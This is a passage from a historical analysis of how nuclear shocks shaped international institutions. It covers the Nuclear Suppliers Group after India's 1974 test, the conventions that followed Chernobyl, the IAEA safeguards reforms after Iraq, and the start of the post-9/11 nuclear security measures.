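Commercial competition gave Washington another reason, besides India's test, to worry about nuclear exports in 1974. Oil prices had soared in 1973, which made nuclear power more attractive, and European firms were competing for the new customers. The historian Jayita Sarkar puts more weight on this competition than most accounts do. Her paper *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (2019) reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, while West Germany's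 rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. As American firms lost market share, Washington had less power to impose conditions through its own sales.

Some of the European deals included the kinds of plants the March paper had covered. France negotiated to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with enrichment technology. Cleary dates the Pakistani case from 1972 in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. American policy may have made the problem worse. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers, which gave France and West Germany another reason to develop and sell their own technology.

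Sarkar also quotes an Indian diplomat in Washington, who wrote in November 1974 that Kissinger's main concern was the rapid spread of power reactors after the rise in oil prices. An Indian official had an obvious interest in that explanation, so his report is weak evidence that the test mattered little. The American records are more convincing, and they show that the officials who wrote the March paper were worried about exports before India's test, while the plan for a multilateral conference appeared only after it.

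The Brazilian deal can't explain why Kissinger approved the conference in August 1974, because it did not alarm his officials until the following spring. It helps explain why they worked so hard to bring France in. If France stayed away, West Germany would too, and the other suppliers would have no forum for questioning the deal. Exports therefore explain most of the group's agenda, but Kissinger decided to take that agenda to a conference because of the test.

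Even the French decision may have owed little to India. Giscard won the presidency on 19 May 1974, the day after the explosion. He was the first president of the Fifth Republic from outside the Gaullist movement, whose leaders had kept France independent of American nuclear policy. He favoured stronger controls than his Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and French officials told the British that he took a more positive view of non-proliferation than his predecessors. His narrow election victory explains France's new attitude at least as well as the Indian test does, though the dates alone might suggest that France was responding to the test.

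### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The NSG grew after 1975 and had fifteen members by early 1978, including Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Press leaks had made its secrecy awkward, and developing countries were complaining of a cartel. The suppliers agreed to publish the guidelines at their meeting of 20–21 September 1977, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. A working group met that summer, but the full group did not meet again until March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

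France was the main obstacle. It still rejected comprehensive safeguards and argued that more meetings would make other countries think the suppliers were ganging up on them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue the meetings. But President Carter, who took office in 1977, cared most about reprocessing, and his administration turned to a new international study of nuclear fuel that included buyers as well as suppliers. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had shelved the question of comprehensive safeguards.

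The guidelines remained in use, but members had no regular forum for updating them. Meanwhile, the trigger list didn't cover the ordinary industrial goods Pakistan was buying for its centrifuges, such as inverters. These control the frequency of an electric current and are used in lifts as well as enrichment plants. Britain had information about Pakistan's interest in inverters as early as 1976, but two years later it was still asking other governments one by one to stop selling them.

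Stewart argues that regular meetings would probably have made the NSG a central forum for controlling such goods. That may be right, but the meetings would have come too late to stop Pakistan's first centrifuges, which were working by 1978. Britain also had reason to avoid the group because it feared that the Soviet Union, a member, would exploit the affair to draw Pakistan closer. Meetings might have helped more in the 1980s, when governments adopted controls on these goods slowly and unevenly.

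The older Zangger Committee kept working throughout. According to the NPT Briefing Book, the committee expanded its list in 1978, added detail on centrifuges in 1984 and on reprocessing in 1985, and revised the enrichment section again in 1990. Britain took its 1981 proposal for controls on centrifuge parts to the committee. British officials thought that its wider membership and its basis in the NPT made it harder to attack as a club of nuclear haves. The link to the treaty had kept France out in the early 1970s, but it also gave the committee continuing work that did not depend on alarm about India.

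In 1975 the IAEA's director general set up an expert panel within the agency, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to advise on how well inspections work. The timing suggests a connection with India's test, but the NPT had also given the agency many new inspections to organise, so it may have needed such advice anyway.

### The four questions answered

The proposal for supplier talks predated India's test, as did most of the rules on enrichment and reprocessing, but the conference did not. A stricter standard is whether the earlier proposal contained the main features of the later institution. The March paper meets that standard in content but not in form.

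India's test persuaded Kissinger to support a policy that had lost high-level backing under Nixon. It also brought the Soviet Union in near the start, whereas the March plan had left it until last. The test did not win over France, which Kissinger persuaded with concessions after a change of president in Paris. The policy's main ideas did not come from the test either, since the Zangger list already required safeguards on any new reactor like the one India had used, and enrichment had played no part in the test.

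The resulting institution was a small group of exporters with no treaty and no central office. Its scope was wider than the Zangger Committee's because it covered technology, but it decided by consensus, so any member could block a stricter condition. Members could also make exceptions, as they did for India in 2008.

Suppliers would probably have coordinated in some form by about 1976 even without India's test. Officials intended to start talking to suppliers in 1974, and the Brazilian and Pakistani deals would have made those talks urgent. A single group that included both France and the Soviet Union is less certain, because it depended on Kissinger's personal involvement, and he had shown little interest in the subject before the test.

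## Chernobyl: a shock that turned existing drafts into treaties

On 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, IAEA members adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. One requires governments to warn each other, and the other sets terms for sending help. Negotiators finished both drafts in four weeks, largely because experts at the agency had already written voluntary guidelines on the same subjects. Before the accident, most governments had been unwilling to go beyond guidelines. An association of power-station operators followed in 1989, and a treaty on reactor safety in 1994.

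### From the explosion to the signatures

The reactor exploded early on 26 April. Soviet authorities did not announce the accident publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the radioactive material. The Los Angeles Times (1986) put the delay at 68 hours. In early May the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, travelled to the Soviet Union with two senior experts, at Moscow's invitation according to the IAEA's annual report. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power.

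A week later the Board of Governors, a committee of member states that directs the agency's work between annual conferences, asked Blix to convene government experts to draft two agreements urgently. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the drafts and a record of the final debate. Later in August, Soviet specialists explained the accident to some 500 experts, also in Vienna.

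The agency's General Conference, in which every member has a seat, adopted the conventions at a special session and opened them for signature the same day. That autumn, Blix told the United Nations that some 60 states had signed. The notification convention needed only three states to accept it as binding and entered into force on 27 October. The assistance convention followed on 26 February 1987.

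### What the conventions require

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. It covers all reactors, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste stores, transport and the nuclear power sources in some satellites. The government concerned must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then pass on any information that could help those countries protect their people, such as the make-up of the release, the weather and radiation monitoring results.

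The convention lets the country where an accident happens judge whether the release is significant enough to report. Italy, Austria and Switzerland had proposed a more objective test, under which a country would have to notify others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures for its own population. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so they would probably disagree about what was significant too. At the special session, the Netherlands asked governments to apply a similar test voluntarily. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the conference rejected attempts to lower the threshold in the treaty itself.

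Accidents with nuclear weapons caused the longest argument. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the convention to cover accidents of every kind. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. India's expert replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as the weapon states claimed, those states would have virtually nothing to report. The experts eventually added Article 3, which says states "may" report other accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said they would do so voluntarily.

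In a less noticed omission, the convention does not require a country to report a radioactive cloud that reaches it from abroad. Argentina's expert complained that the meeting had dropped an article requiring such countries to send their measurements to the IAEA, which could have passed them on to countries further along the cloud's path. The world had learned of Chernobyl from such measurements at a Swedish power station.

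Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a government may ask other states or the IAEA for experts, equipment or medical care. The states it asks must promptly reply whether they can provide them and on what terms, but the convention does not oblige anyone to help. The government receiving help directs the work on its own territory and repays the helpers' costs unless they waive them. It must also give foreign personnel legal immunity and protect them against claims for damage, though a state can opt out of these last two duties when it joins.

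Luxembourg's expert objected that a country could cause an accident, send help to a neighbour it had contaminated, and then charge the neighbour for the help. He thought his government was very unlikely to sign. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, lists Luxembourg as having signed the notification convention but not the assistance convention by August 1987.

### How much the guidelines supplied

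The IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) offered standard terms that two governments could put into a treaty or accept quickly during an emergency. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985), also non-binding, dealt with warnings between neighbouring countries.

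On 21 May 1986, the Board asked for two agreements that took both sets of guidelines into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). This instruction is the clearest evidence of a link between the guidelines and the conventions, and the wording of the texts confirms it.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents to report | A release that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same wording |
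| Practical trigger | Notify a neighbour when the plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities and its planning zone crosses the border | None |
| Information to send | Seven items, including weather and monitoring results | Eight items, mostly the same |
| Joint emergency plans | Neighbours prepare and test them together | Left to optional further agreements |
| Control of foreign helpers | Host government directs; the team's own leader keeps immediate control | The same |
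| Costs | Host pays unless the two sides agree otherwise | Free or repaid; helpers consider the needs of poorer countries |
| Claims for damage | Host protects the helpers | The same, but states may opt out |

The experts started work in July with drafts written by the agency's staff. Australia's expert called these drafts invaluable. In the assistance convention's rule on foreign helpers, the experts even kept the word "should" from the guidelines, although most of the treaty uses "shall".

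The negotiators left out some of the most practical advice in the 1985 guidelines. The guidelines tied warnings to a plant's own emergency plan, which would have given governments less room to argue about significance, and recommended regular joint exercises. Argentina's expert listed the chapters on reportable events and integrated planning as unfinished work. Austria's expert said that turning guidelines into draft conventions had taken considerable political will, but he found the level of the compromise "somewhat disappointing".

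Chernobyl's main effect on the treaties' content was probably to widen their geographical scope. The experts' 1985 recommendations were meant for agreements between neighbours with a power station near their common border. Fallout from Chernobyl reached countries that had no border with the Soviet Union and no reason to negotiate with it about a plant in Ukraine. A worldwide treaty solved this problem by giving every member a right to a warning if it might be affected.

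### Three Mile Island and the earlier drafts

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, and the accident did not threaten other countries, but it changed how American companies ran their reactors. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from one company to examine another's plants. The American government also tightened its rules on emergency planning.

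Three Mile Island is less directly connected to the guidelines than to INPO. Neither guideline document mentions the accident, and both trace their origin to a request by the Board of Governors in February 1982, almost three years after it. But *The IAEA Emergency Response System* states that Three Mile Island prompted the agency to re-evaluate its emergency arrangements and issue guidelines. Statements at the 1986 meeting fit this account. Austria's expert recalled that at the agency's 1979 conference his country had called for more attention to cross-border effects, and the American expert said that the United States had made a proposal in 1981.

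Watanabe traces the idea back further, to a 1959 IAEA plan for helping members after a radiation accident. In 1963 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an assistance agreement with the agency, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements in the hope that others would follow. According to the IAEA Bulletin, no other state had signed one with the agency by 1986. Neighbouring European countries began signing their own agreements on warnings and assistance in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. That accident therefore seems to have revived a neglected project.

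By 1985 the project had stalled again. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, described the problem seven months before Chernobyl in *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985). In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries had said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident. American officials wanted to agree on costs and legal liability in advance, but most countries refused to commit to developing such an agreement.

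This makes Chernobyl an unusually clear case of a shock that led governments to adopt terms they already had. Before the accident, they knew the conventions were needed and had the terms in front of them, but declined to make them binding. The American expert told the 1986 meeting that countries had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the last few months. The drafts can fairly be attributed to the previous accident, with some credit to the 1960s models.

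### Whether the Cold War had been the obstacle

Cold War rivals were already cooperating before Chernobyl, though a popular version of the story says the accident forced them to. Soviet experts had helped write both sets of guidelines, the second alongside Americans. In 1984 the Soviet Union and its economic allies also agreed on criteria for telling one another about releases from their power stations.

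In 1983 the IAEA began working on a reporting system for smaller incidents that would include the Soviet bloc and developing countries. GAO reported in 1985 that the Soviet Union had agreed to take part, while the United States was holding back. American officials already exchanged such reports with other industrial countries, and they feared giving Moscow the results of costly analysis without getting much in return. Cold War distrust was keeping Washington out, and it wasn't foolish, since Moscow concealed a far larger accident for almost three days in spring 1986.

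Disputes over money and liability had more to do with the failure to agree on assistance than Cold War rivalry did, and they divided countries that might send help from those that might need it. The 1986 debate didn't follow Cold War lines either. France, an American ally, joined India and Iran in asking for the widest possible notification duty, and the United States resisted covering weapons most strongly.

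In its argument about AI, Chatham House says Chernobyl "catalysed" nuclear safety rules, which fits the record better than "forced". It also claims that such a failure "collapsed political resistance". Resistance to a binding treaty did collapse, but governments that didn't want to report weapons accidents or accept a precise threshold continued to object. Chernobyl also embarrassed the Soviet leadership and gave Gorbachev a reason to show he could be open. A similar accident under a more secretive leader might have produced a treaty without Soviet support.

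### Operators inspect each other

The two conventions apply once something has gone wrong and do not require anyone to run reactors more safely. Power companies took up operating safety before governments did. Their executives met in Paris in 1987, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members are the organisations that run nuclear power stations, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. The founders borrowed much of its method from INPO, which the US industry had set up after Three Mile Island.

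In a WANO peer review, a team of staff from other operators spends a few weeks at a power station. They watch people at work, examine equipment and records, and compare what they find with WANO's standards. The team gives its findings to the station's managers, who are expected to correct the weaknesses. WANO does not normally publish these reports. Confidentiality makes it easier for managers to admit mistakes, but people living near a plant can't check what the reviewers found. WANO has no legal power to close a reactor, so it relies on pressure from other operators, who know that an accident anywhere can turn the public against their own plants.

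The IAEA had begun offering a similar service to governments in the early 1980s. In 1992 it listed eight requests from countries as different as France, Czechoslovakia and China for its safety review teams to visit over the following year. It reported that teams visiting industrialised countries had found very few significant problems, although some plants needed better training or emergency planning.

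### The safety treaty of 1994

The Convention on Nuclear Safety took much longer. Governments adopted it in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. It applies to civil nuclear power stations on land. Members must have a regulator whose work is effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear power, and they must assess the safety of each plant throughout its life. If a government can't bring an older plant up to an acceptable level, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when setting the date.

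Peer review works differently under the convention, because it takes place between governments and mostly on paper. Every three years each member writes a report on how it meets its obligations. Other members read it and send written questions, and officials then discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. No inspector visits a plant, so a country can describe its system more favourably than a visiting team would. There are also no penalties for a poor report. Diplomats call this an "incentive" convention because members are supposed to improve out of a shared interest in safety and a desire not to perform badly in front of each other.

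The treaty came eight years after Chernobyl, too long a gap for the accident alone to explain it. In 1986 governments with large nuclear industries generally preferred to keep reactor standards in national hands, and the accident did not change their minds. Work on the treaty began in earnest only in September 1991, when an IAEA conference on nuclear safety supported the idea and the agency's members asked for an outline of its possible contents.

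By then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Western engineers could see more of the region's reactors. Some of the oldest Soviet-built models had no full containment building, the thick outer shell meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. Germany inherited several of these reactors at Greifswald, on the Baltic coast, when it reunified in 1990, and closed them. An IAEA team found serious problems at Kozloduy in Bulgaria in 1991. The new governments needed the electricity from their reactors and couldn't easily afford replacements. In July 1992 the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies agreed on a programme to make Soviet-designed reactors safer.

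Germany, which was close to many of these plants, was an early supporter of the treaty. A general convention appealed to Western governments because it set standards for Eastern Europe without singling it out, and Eastern governments could join to show that they took safety seriously. The opening of the region therefore explains the treaty's date better than Chernobyl does, but Chernobyl was why old Soviet-built reactors frightened people so much. Had the same defects come to light in 1990 without the accident, Western governments might have treated them mainly as a matter for technical aid.

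### The four questions answered

The proposals for notification and assistance were clearly older than Chernobyl. The guidelines contained most of the main features of both treaties, and matched them more closely than the American plan of March 1974 matched the Nuclear Suppliers Group. INPO was already operating and gave WANO a model. The agency had published voluntary standards for reactors since the 1970s, but no comparable draft of a safety treaty existed in 1986.

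Chernobyl led governments to accept binding duties that most of them had rejected a year earlier, and to extend those duties beyond immediate neighbours. It also brought Soviet and Western operators into one association. It influenced the 1994 convention indirectly, by raising fears about a particular group of reactors.

Chernobyl led to three treaties and an industry association, but no new intergovernmental organisation. The IAEA passes on warnings and requests for help, keeps the lists of contacts, and acts as secretariat for the meetings on reactor safety. Governments liked this arrangement partly because it was cheap. At the 1986 meeting, the American and Brazilian experts welcomed the lack of new financial obligations, while Sweden's expert warned that the agency would have more work and need stronger support.

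Without Chernobyl, European neighbours would probably have kept signing agreements with each other, and a worldwide notification treaty might have followed in the 1990s, when the former Soviet bloc became more open. The assistance convention seems less likely, because the arguments over costs and liability showed no sign of ending in 1985. American and West European operators would probably have expanded their exchanges anyway, but a single association with a centre in Moscow seems unlikely before 1991. Some agreement on reactor safety was likely once Western governments had seen the plants in Eastern Europe, but it might have covered only that region.

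## Iraq in 1991: a shock that gave an existing body new powers

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the declared nuclear fuel in place. Within a year, other inspectors had uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had accepted comprehensive safeguards. The agency's accounts were correct, but they covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare.

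### What the inspectors found

Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to declare any material it could use in a nuclear weapon, and any related equipment and sites, and to let inspectors remove or destroy them. Iraq at first replied that it had nothing of the kind. Inspectors started work in mid-May. On 28 June a team near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with huge pieces of equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive the inspectors away.

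The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few export officials were watching for them. Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had worked on three methods of enrichment, and eleven days later the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. In September another team found weapon design documents in Baghdad. Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days because it would not give the documents back. Iraq had enriched far too little uranium for a bomb, and specialists later disagreed about how many more years it needed.

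### Why safeguards had missed it

Governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement for NPT members in 1970 and 1971. It gave the IAEA the right and the duty to make sure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the country had declared it. But in routine inspections, inspectors only checked declared material at agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

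West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries without nuclear weapons had wanted these limits because they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or learn commercial secrets. The gap that Iraq used was therefore partly deliberate, since the negotiators had accepted a lower chance of detecting cheating to get an agreement that the main industrial states would sign.

The agreement also allowed special inspections, which could go beyond the declared sites, but the agency had never used one to look for a hidden plant. It would have needed a reason to request one, but it had no intelligence service and received little information from governments that did. This weakness was already known in June 1981, when former IAEA inspector Roger Richter told a US Senate committee, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, that the agency did not look for clandestine operations and that its work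 was in effect accounting.

Accounting still had some value. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb quickly. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but they came only about twice a year.

### Emergency powers for one country

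Security Council Resolution 687 set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, rather than to UNSCOM, even though the IAEA had just missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. UNSCOM helped the IAEA and named extra sites for it to inspect. Blix formed a separate Action Team for the job, outside the agency's ordinary safeguards department.

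The Action Team had powers that no safeguards agreement provided. It could go anywhere in Iraq without the government's consent, it used aerial photographs and intelligence from UN members, and it supervised the demolition of the buildings where Iraq had worked on weapon design. Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until it complied, yet it obstructed the inspectors for years. They left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. The Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission a year later and closed that one in 2007.

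No other government would have accepted such terms voluntarily, so the arrangements for Iraq could not serve as a general model. But the IAEA's staff learned from them what they could find with wider access, outside information and better laboratory methods.

### The suppliers meet again

The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, more than thirteen years after its last full meeting. Stewart gives the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason, but the post-war inspections cannot explain the meeting because they began two months after it. The British files he cites include a paper on the group's membership dated 4 January, before the fighting started.

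By then, governments had other reasons to worry about Iraq. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow airport intercepted capacitors bound for Iraq that could help set off a nuclear weapon. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. A few weeks later, at the NPT review conference, a committee called on suppliers to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale and to consult on useful items that the treaty's export rule did not cover. So the suppliers were shocked mostly by the war and by what they already knew of Iraq's purchases.

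The meeting in The Hague set up a working group on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It met four times and finished in January 1992. Its chairman, Carlton Thorne, later said that "the dual-use problem was not suddenly discovered" because of Iraq, and Britain had already faced it in the 1970s with Pakistan's inverters. But Thorne gave the war much of the credit for the support that made early agreement possible.

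The suppliers adopted the new controls in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The dual-use list includes machine tools, special steels and inverters. Members are not supposed to export a listed item if the buyer would use it in a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant, or if the risk of diversion is too great. They also agreed to meet at least once a year and to tell one another when they refused a licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country could not simply go to the next. Some of these governments also wanted to protect their own programmes. According to Stewart, Britain's defence ministry worried that other members might apply the rules to sales to nuclear-weapon states.

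In Warsaw the suppliers also made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, which they had failed to agree on in 1975. By March 1991, again before the inspections, France had indicated that it was ready to accept this condition. Stewart attributes the change partly to Iraq and partly to the end of the Cold War, which had left France little reason to stay outside the NPT. France joined the treaty on 3 August 1992. Many other suppliers had already adopted the condition on their own, the United States as early as 1978. Governments still disagreed about enrichment and reprocessing, so the group could not go beyond its earlier promise to exercise restraint.

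The exporters also deepened developing countries' resentment of the controls by acting through a suppliers' group instead of the IAEA, where buyers have a say.

### From Iraq to Programme 93+2

The IAEA's Board began with changes that needed no new treaty. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared sites. It also told members to supply the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, a country could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be nearly complete.

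In 1993 the agency began a wider review, named Programme 93+2 because it was meant to produce results in two years, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. The staff divided their proposals into those the agency could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. The first set included environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited, and the Board let the agency go ahead with it in June 1995. For the second set, a committee of member states spent most of a year negotiating a standard text. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

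As in 1971, countries with large civil nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, did not want extra inspections that their competitors in nuclear-weapon states would escape. The protocol lets a government shield commercial secrets during a visit, and the nuclear-weapon states agreed to accept parts of it. All five now have protocols, as does India, though these differ significantly from the model, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021).

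### What the Additional Protocol adds

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, all buildings on nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors may go | Agreed points in declared facilities; elsewhere only by special inspection | Also anywhere on a nuclear site, and to mines, workshops and laboratories |
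| Notice of a visit | Between 24 hours and a week for most routine inspections | Usually 24 hours; as little as two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | At places inspectors already visit | Also at other locations the agency names |
| Visas | No general rule | Multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year |

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that are very difficult to clean away. By measuring the isotopes in a single particle, analysts can tell whether someone has enriched uranium nearby and roughly to what level. A government may be able to move a calutron out of a building before inspectors arrive, but it will have more trouble removing every trace of the machine's use.

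The protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. They can't systematically check every declaration, and they need a reason to request access to a place the state has not declared. If Iraq had signed such a protocol in the 1980s, the agency would still have needed a clue pointing to Tarmiya, the undeclared site north of Baghdad where most of the calutrons were. Export reports, a satellite image or a tip from another government might have provided one. The protocol would have made secrecy harder and riskier for Iraq, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone found the plant.

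### Why it is voluntary

The IAEA cannot rewrite its agreements with members on its own. An older safeguards document, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, states that its provisions bind a state only when that state's own agreement includes them. The Additional Protocol works the same way. Many governments also hold that a comprehensive agreement already satisfies their duty under the NPT. The website Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft final document from an NPT review conference, which calls joining the protocol "the sovereign decision of any State" but treats the protocol as a legal obligation once it is in force.

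Some governments joined quickly. Australia signed its protocol in September 1997, on the day the Board approved it, and brought it into force by December. Algeria was slower. The Board approved its protocol in 2004, but Algeria did not sign until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have never signed. Brazil objects to taking on more duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals, and Egypt objects to this while Israel remains outside the NPT.

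In mid-2025, the IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force, about three-quarters of the 191 with some kind of safeguards agreement. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds Guinea and Somalia, which brought theirs into force in 2026, so the total is now probably 146. Even after a state's protocol is in force, the IAEA has to study the country as a whole before it will conclude that all the nuclear material there is in peaceful use. According to the European Union, it had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others.

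Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, but never ratified it. In June 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that Iran was ignoring Security Council and Board resolutions calling on it to apply the protocol. Their statement, reproduced in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), also described breaches of Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which is compulsory. A mandatory protocol would therefore not have solved the problem in Iran, because the government has refused access it already owed.

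### How much was due to Iraq

North Korea and South Africa also surprised the agency in these years, and NTI lists them alongside Iraq in explaining why the agency needed new tools. North Korea gave incomplete declarations and then refused to cooperate, while South Africa revealed a secret weapons programme it had already dismantled. The order of events helps to separate the effects of the three cases.

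The Board's decisions of February 1992 were a response to Iraq. They came before the first inspection in North Korea, that May, and more than a year before South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that his country had built six bombs. Programme 93+2 began after all three cases, and North Korea and South Africa taught the agency things that Iraq had not. In North Korea, samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The episode showed that the new methods worked, but also that special inspections were too confrontational for regular use. In South Africa, inspectors had to work out whether a cooperating government had declared everything, which required old production records and wide access.

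The end of the Cold War made it easier to change inspections. Moscow had been Iraq's main arms supplier, and a few years earlier it might well have vetoed a measure like Resolution 687. Better relations also made governments more willing to give the agency intelligence, including the American satellite images that Blix showed the Board in the North Korean case. But the reason to change inspections came from Iraq, and North Korea kept the pressure on during the long negotiation that followed.

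### A shock that needed an existing agency

The case is a poor fit for the strong version of the claim about shocks. Iraq was among the largest shocks in the history of non-proliferation, yet the only new international organisation it produced was UNSCOM, which was temporary. Its most lasting results were additional powers for the IAEA, then 34 years old, and new rules for a suppliers' group that had existed since 1975.

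The reform also depended on what the IAEA already had. The Action Team could start within weeks because the agency already employed people who knew how to inspect nuclear plants. The protocol could be short because it added to agreements that more than a hundred countries had already accepted. If no inspectorate had existed in 1991, governments would have had to agree on its membership, budget and voting rules before they could discuss undeclared sites. The case doesn't show how the IAEA itself began, so it can't refute the strong version on its own. But shocks can also give existing bodies new powers, and an account in which they only create new bodies leaves out much of what they do.

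### The four questions answered

The main ideas about export controls dated from the suppliers' talks of the 1970s. Critics had described the problem with inspections by 1981, and the standard agreement already included a right to look further, but nobody had drafted anything close to the Additional Protocol. Much of the protocol's content came from experience in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa.

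Iraq led governments to expect the agency to look for what a country had not declared, and industrial states dropped enough of their objections to let it do so. Before 1991, most governments had been content for the agency to confirm that declared material was where it should be. Iraq had less influence on France, which had begun changing its policy before the inspections started.

The reforms added new powers to the existing system, which widened the scope of safeguards and kept the same agency in charge. Joining was voluntary for each state, which made agreement easier but left out some of the countries that mattered most.

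The suppliers would probably have agreed on dual-use controls by the mid-1990s even without Iraq, since the proposals were old and France's position was shifting. It is less certain that inspections would have been strengthened. North Korea might have prompted a similar reform a few years later, but the agency caught North Korea's false declaration with methods and intelligence it had acquired largely because of Iraq. Without them, the agency might have accepted the declaration in 1992 and seen no need for reform.

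## The attacks of 11 September 2001: a shock answered in many places at once

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States but involved no nuclear material or site. Governments inferred that terrorists willing to kill on that scale might also steal material for a bomb or attack a reactor. Over the next fifteen years they responded with seven separate measures, though three of these had begun before the attacks.

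| Response | Legal form | Members | Task | Under way before the attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear security plan and fund, 2002 | Agency programme with voluntary funding | Open to all IAEA members | Helps governments guard material and sites | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | Informal partnership | 11 states at first, later 112 | Coordinates searches of suspect ships and aircraft | No |
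| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Binding resolution | All UN members | Requires laws and controls to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | No |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2005 | Treaty, in force since 2007 | States that ratify it | Makes nuclear terrorism a crime | Yes, since 1996 |
| Amendment to the physical protection convention, 2005 | Treaty amendment, in force since 2016 | Convention members that ratify it | Extends the duty to guard material to domestic sites | Yes; expert work since 1999 |
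| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, 2006 | Informal partnership | 89 states by the 2020s | Runs exercises and shares expertise | No |
| Nuclear security summits, 2010–16 | Leaders' meetings with voluntary pledges | About 50 governments | Gathered pledges to secure or remove material | No |

### Three responses that had already begun

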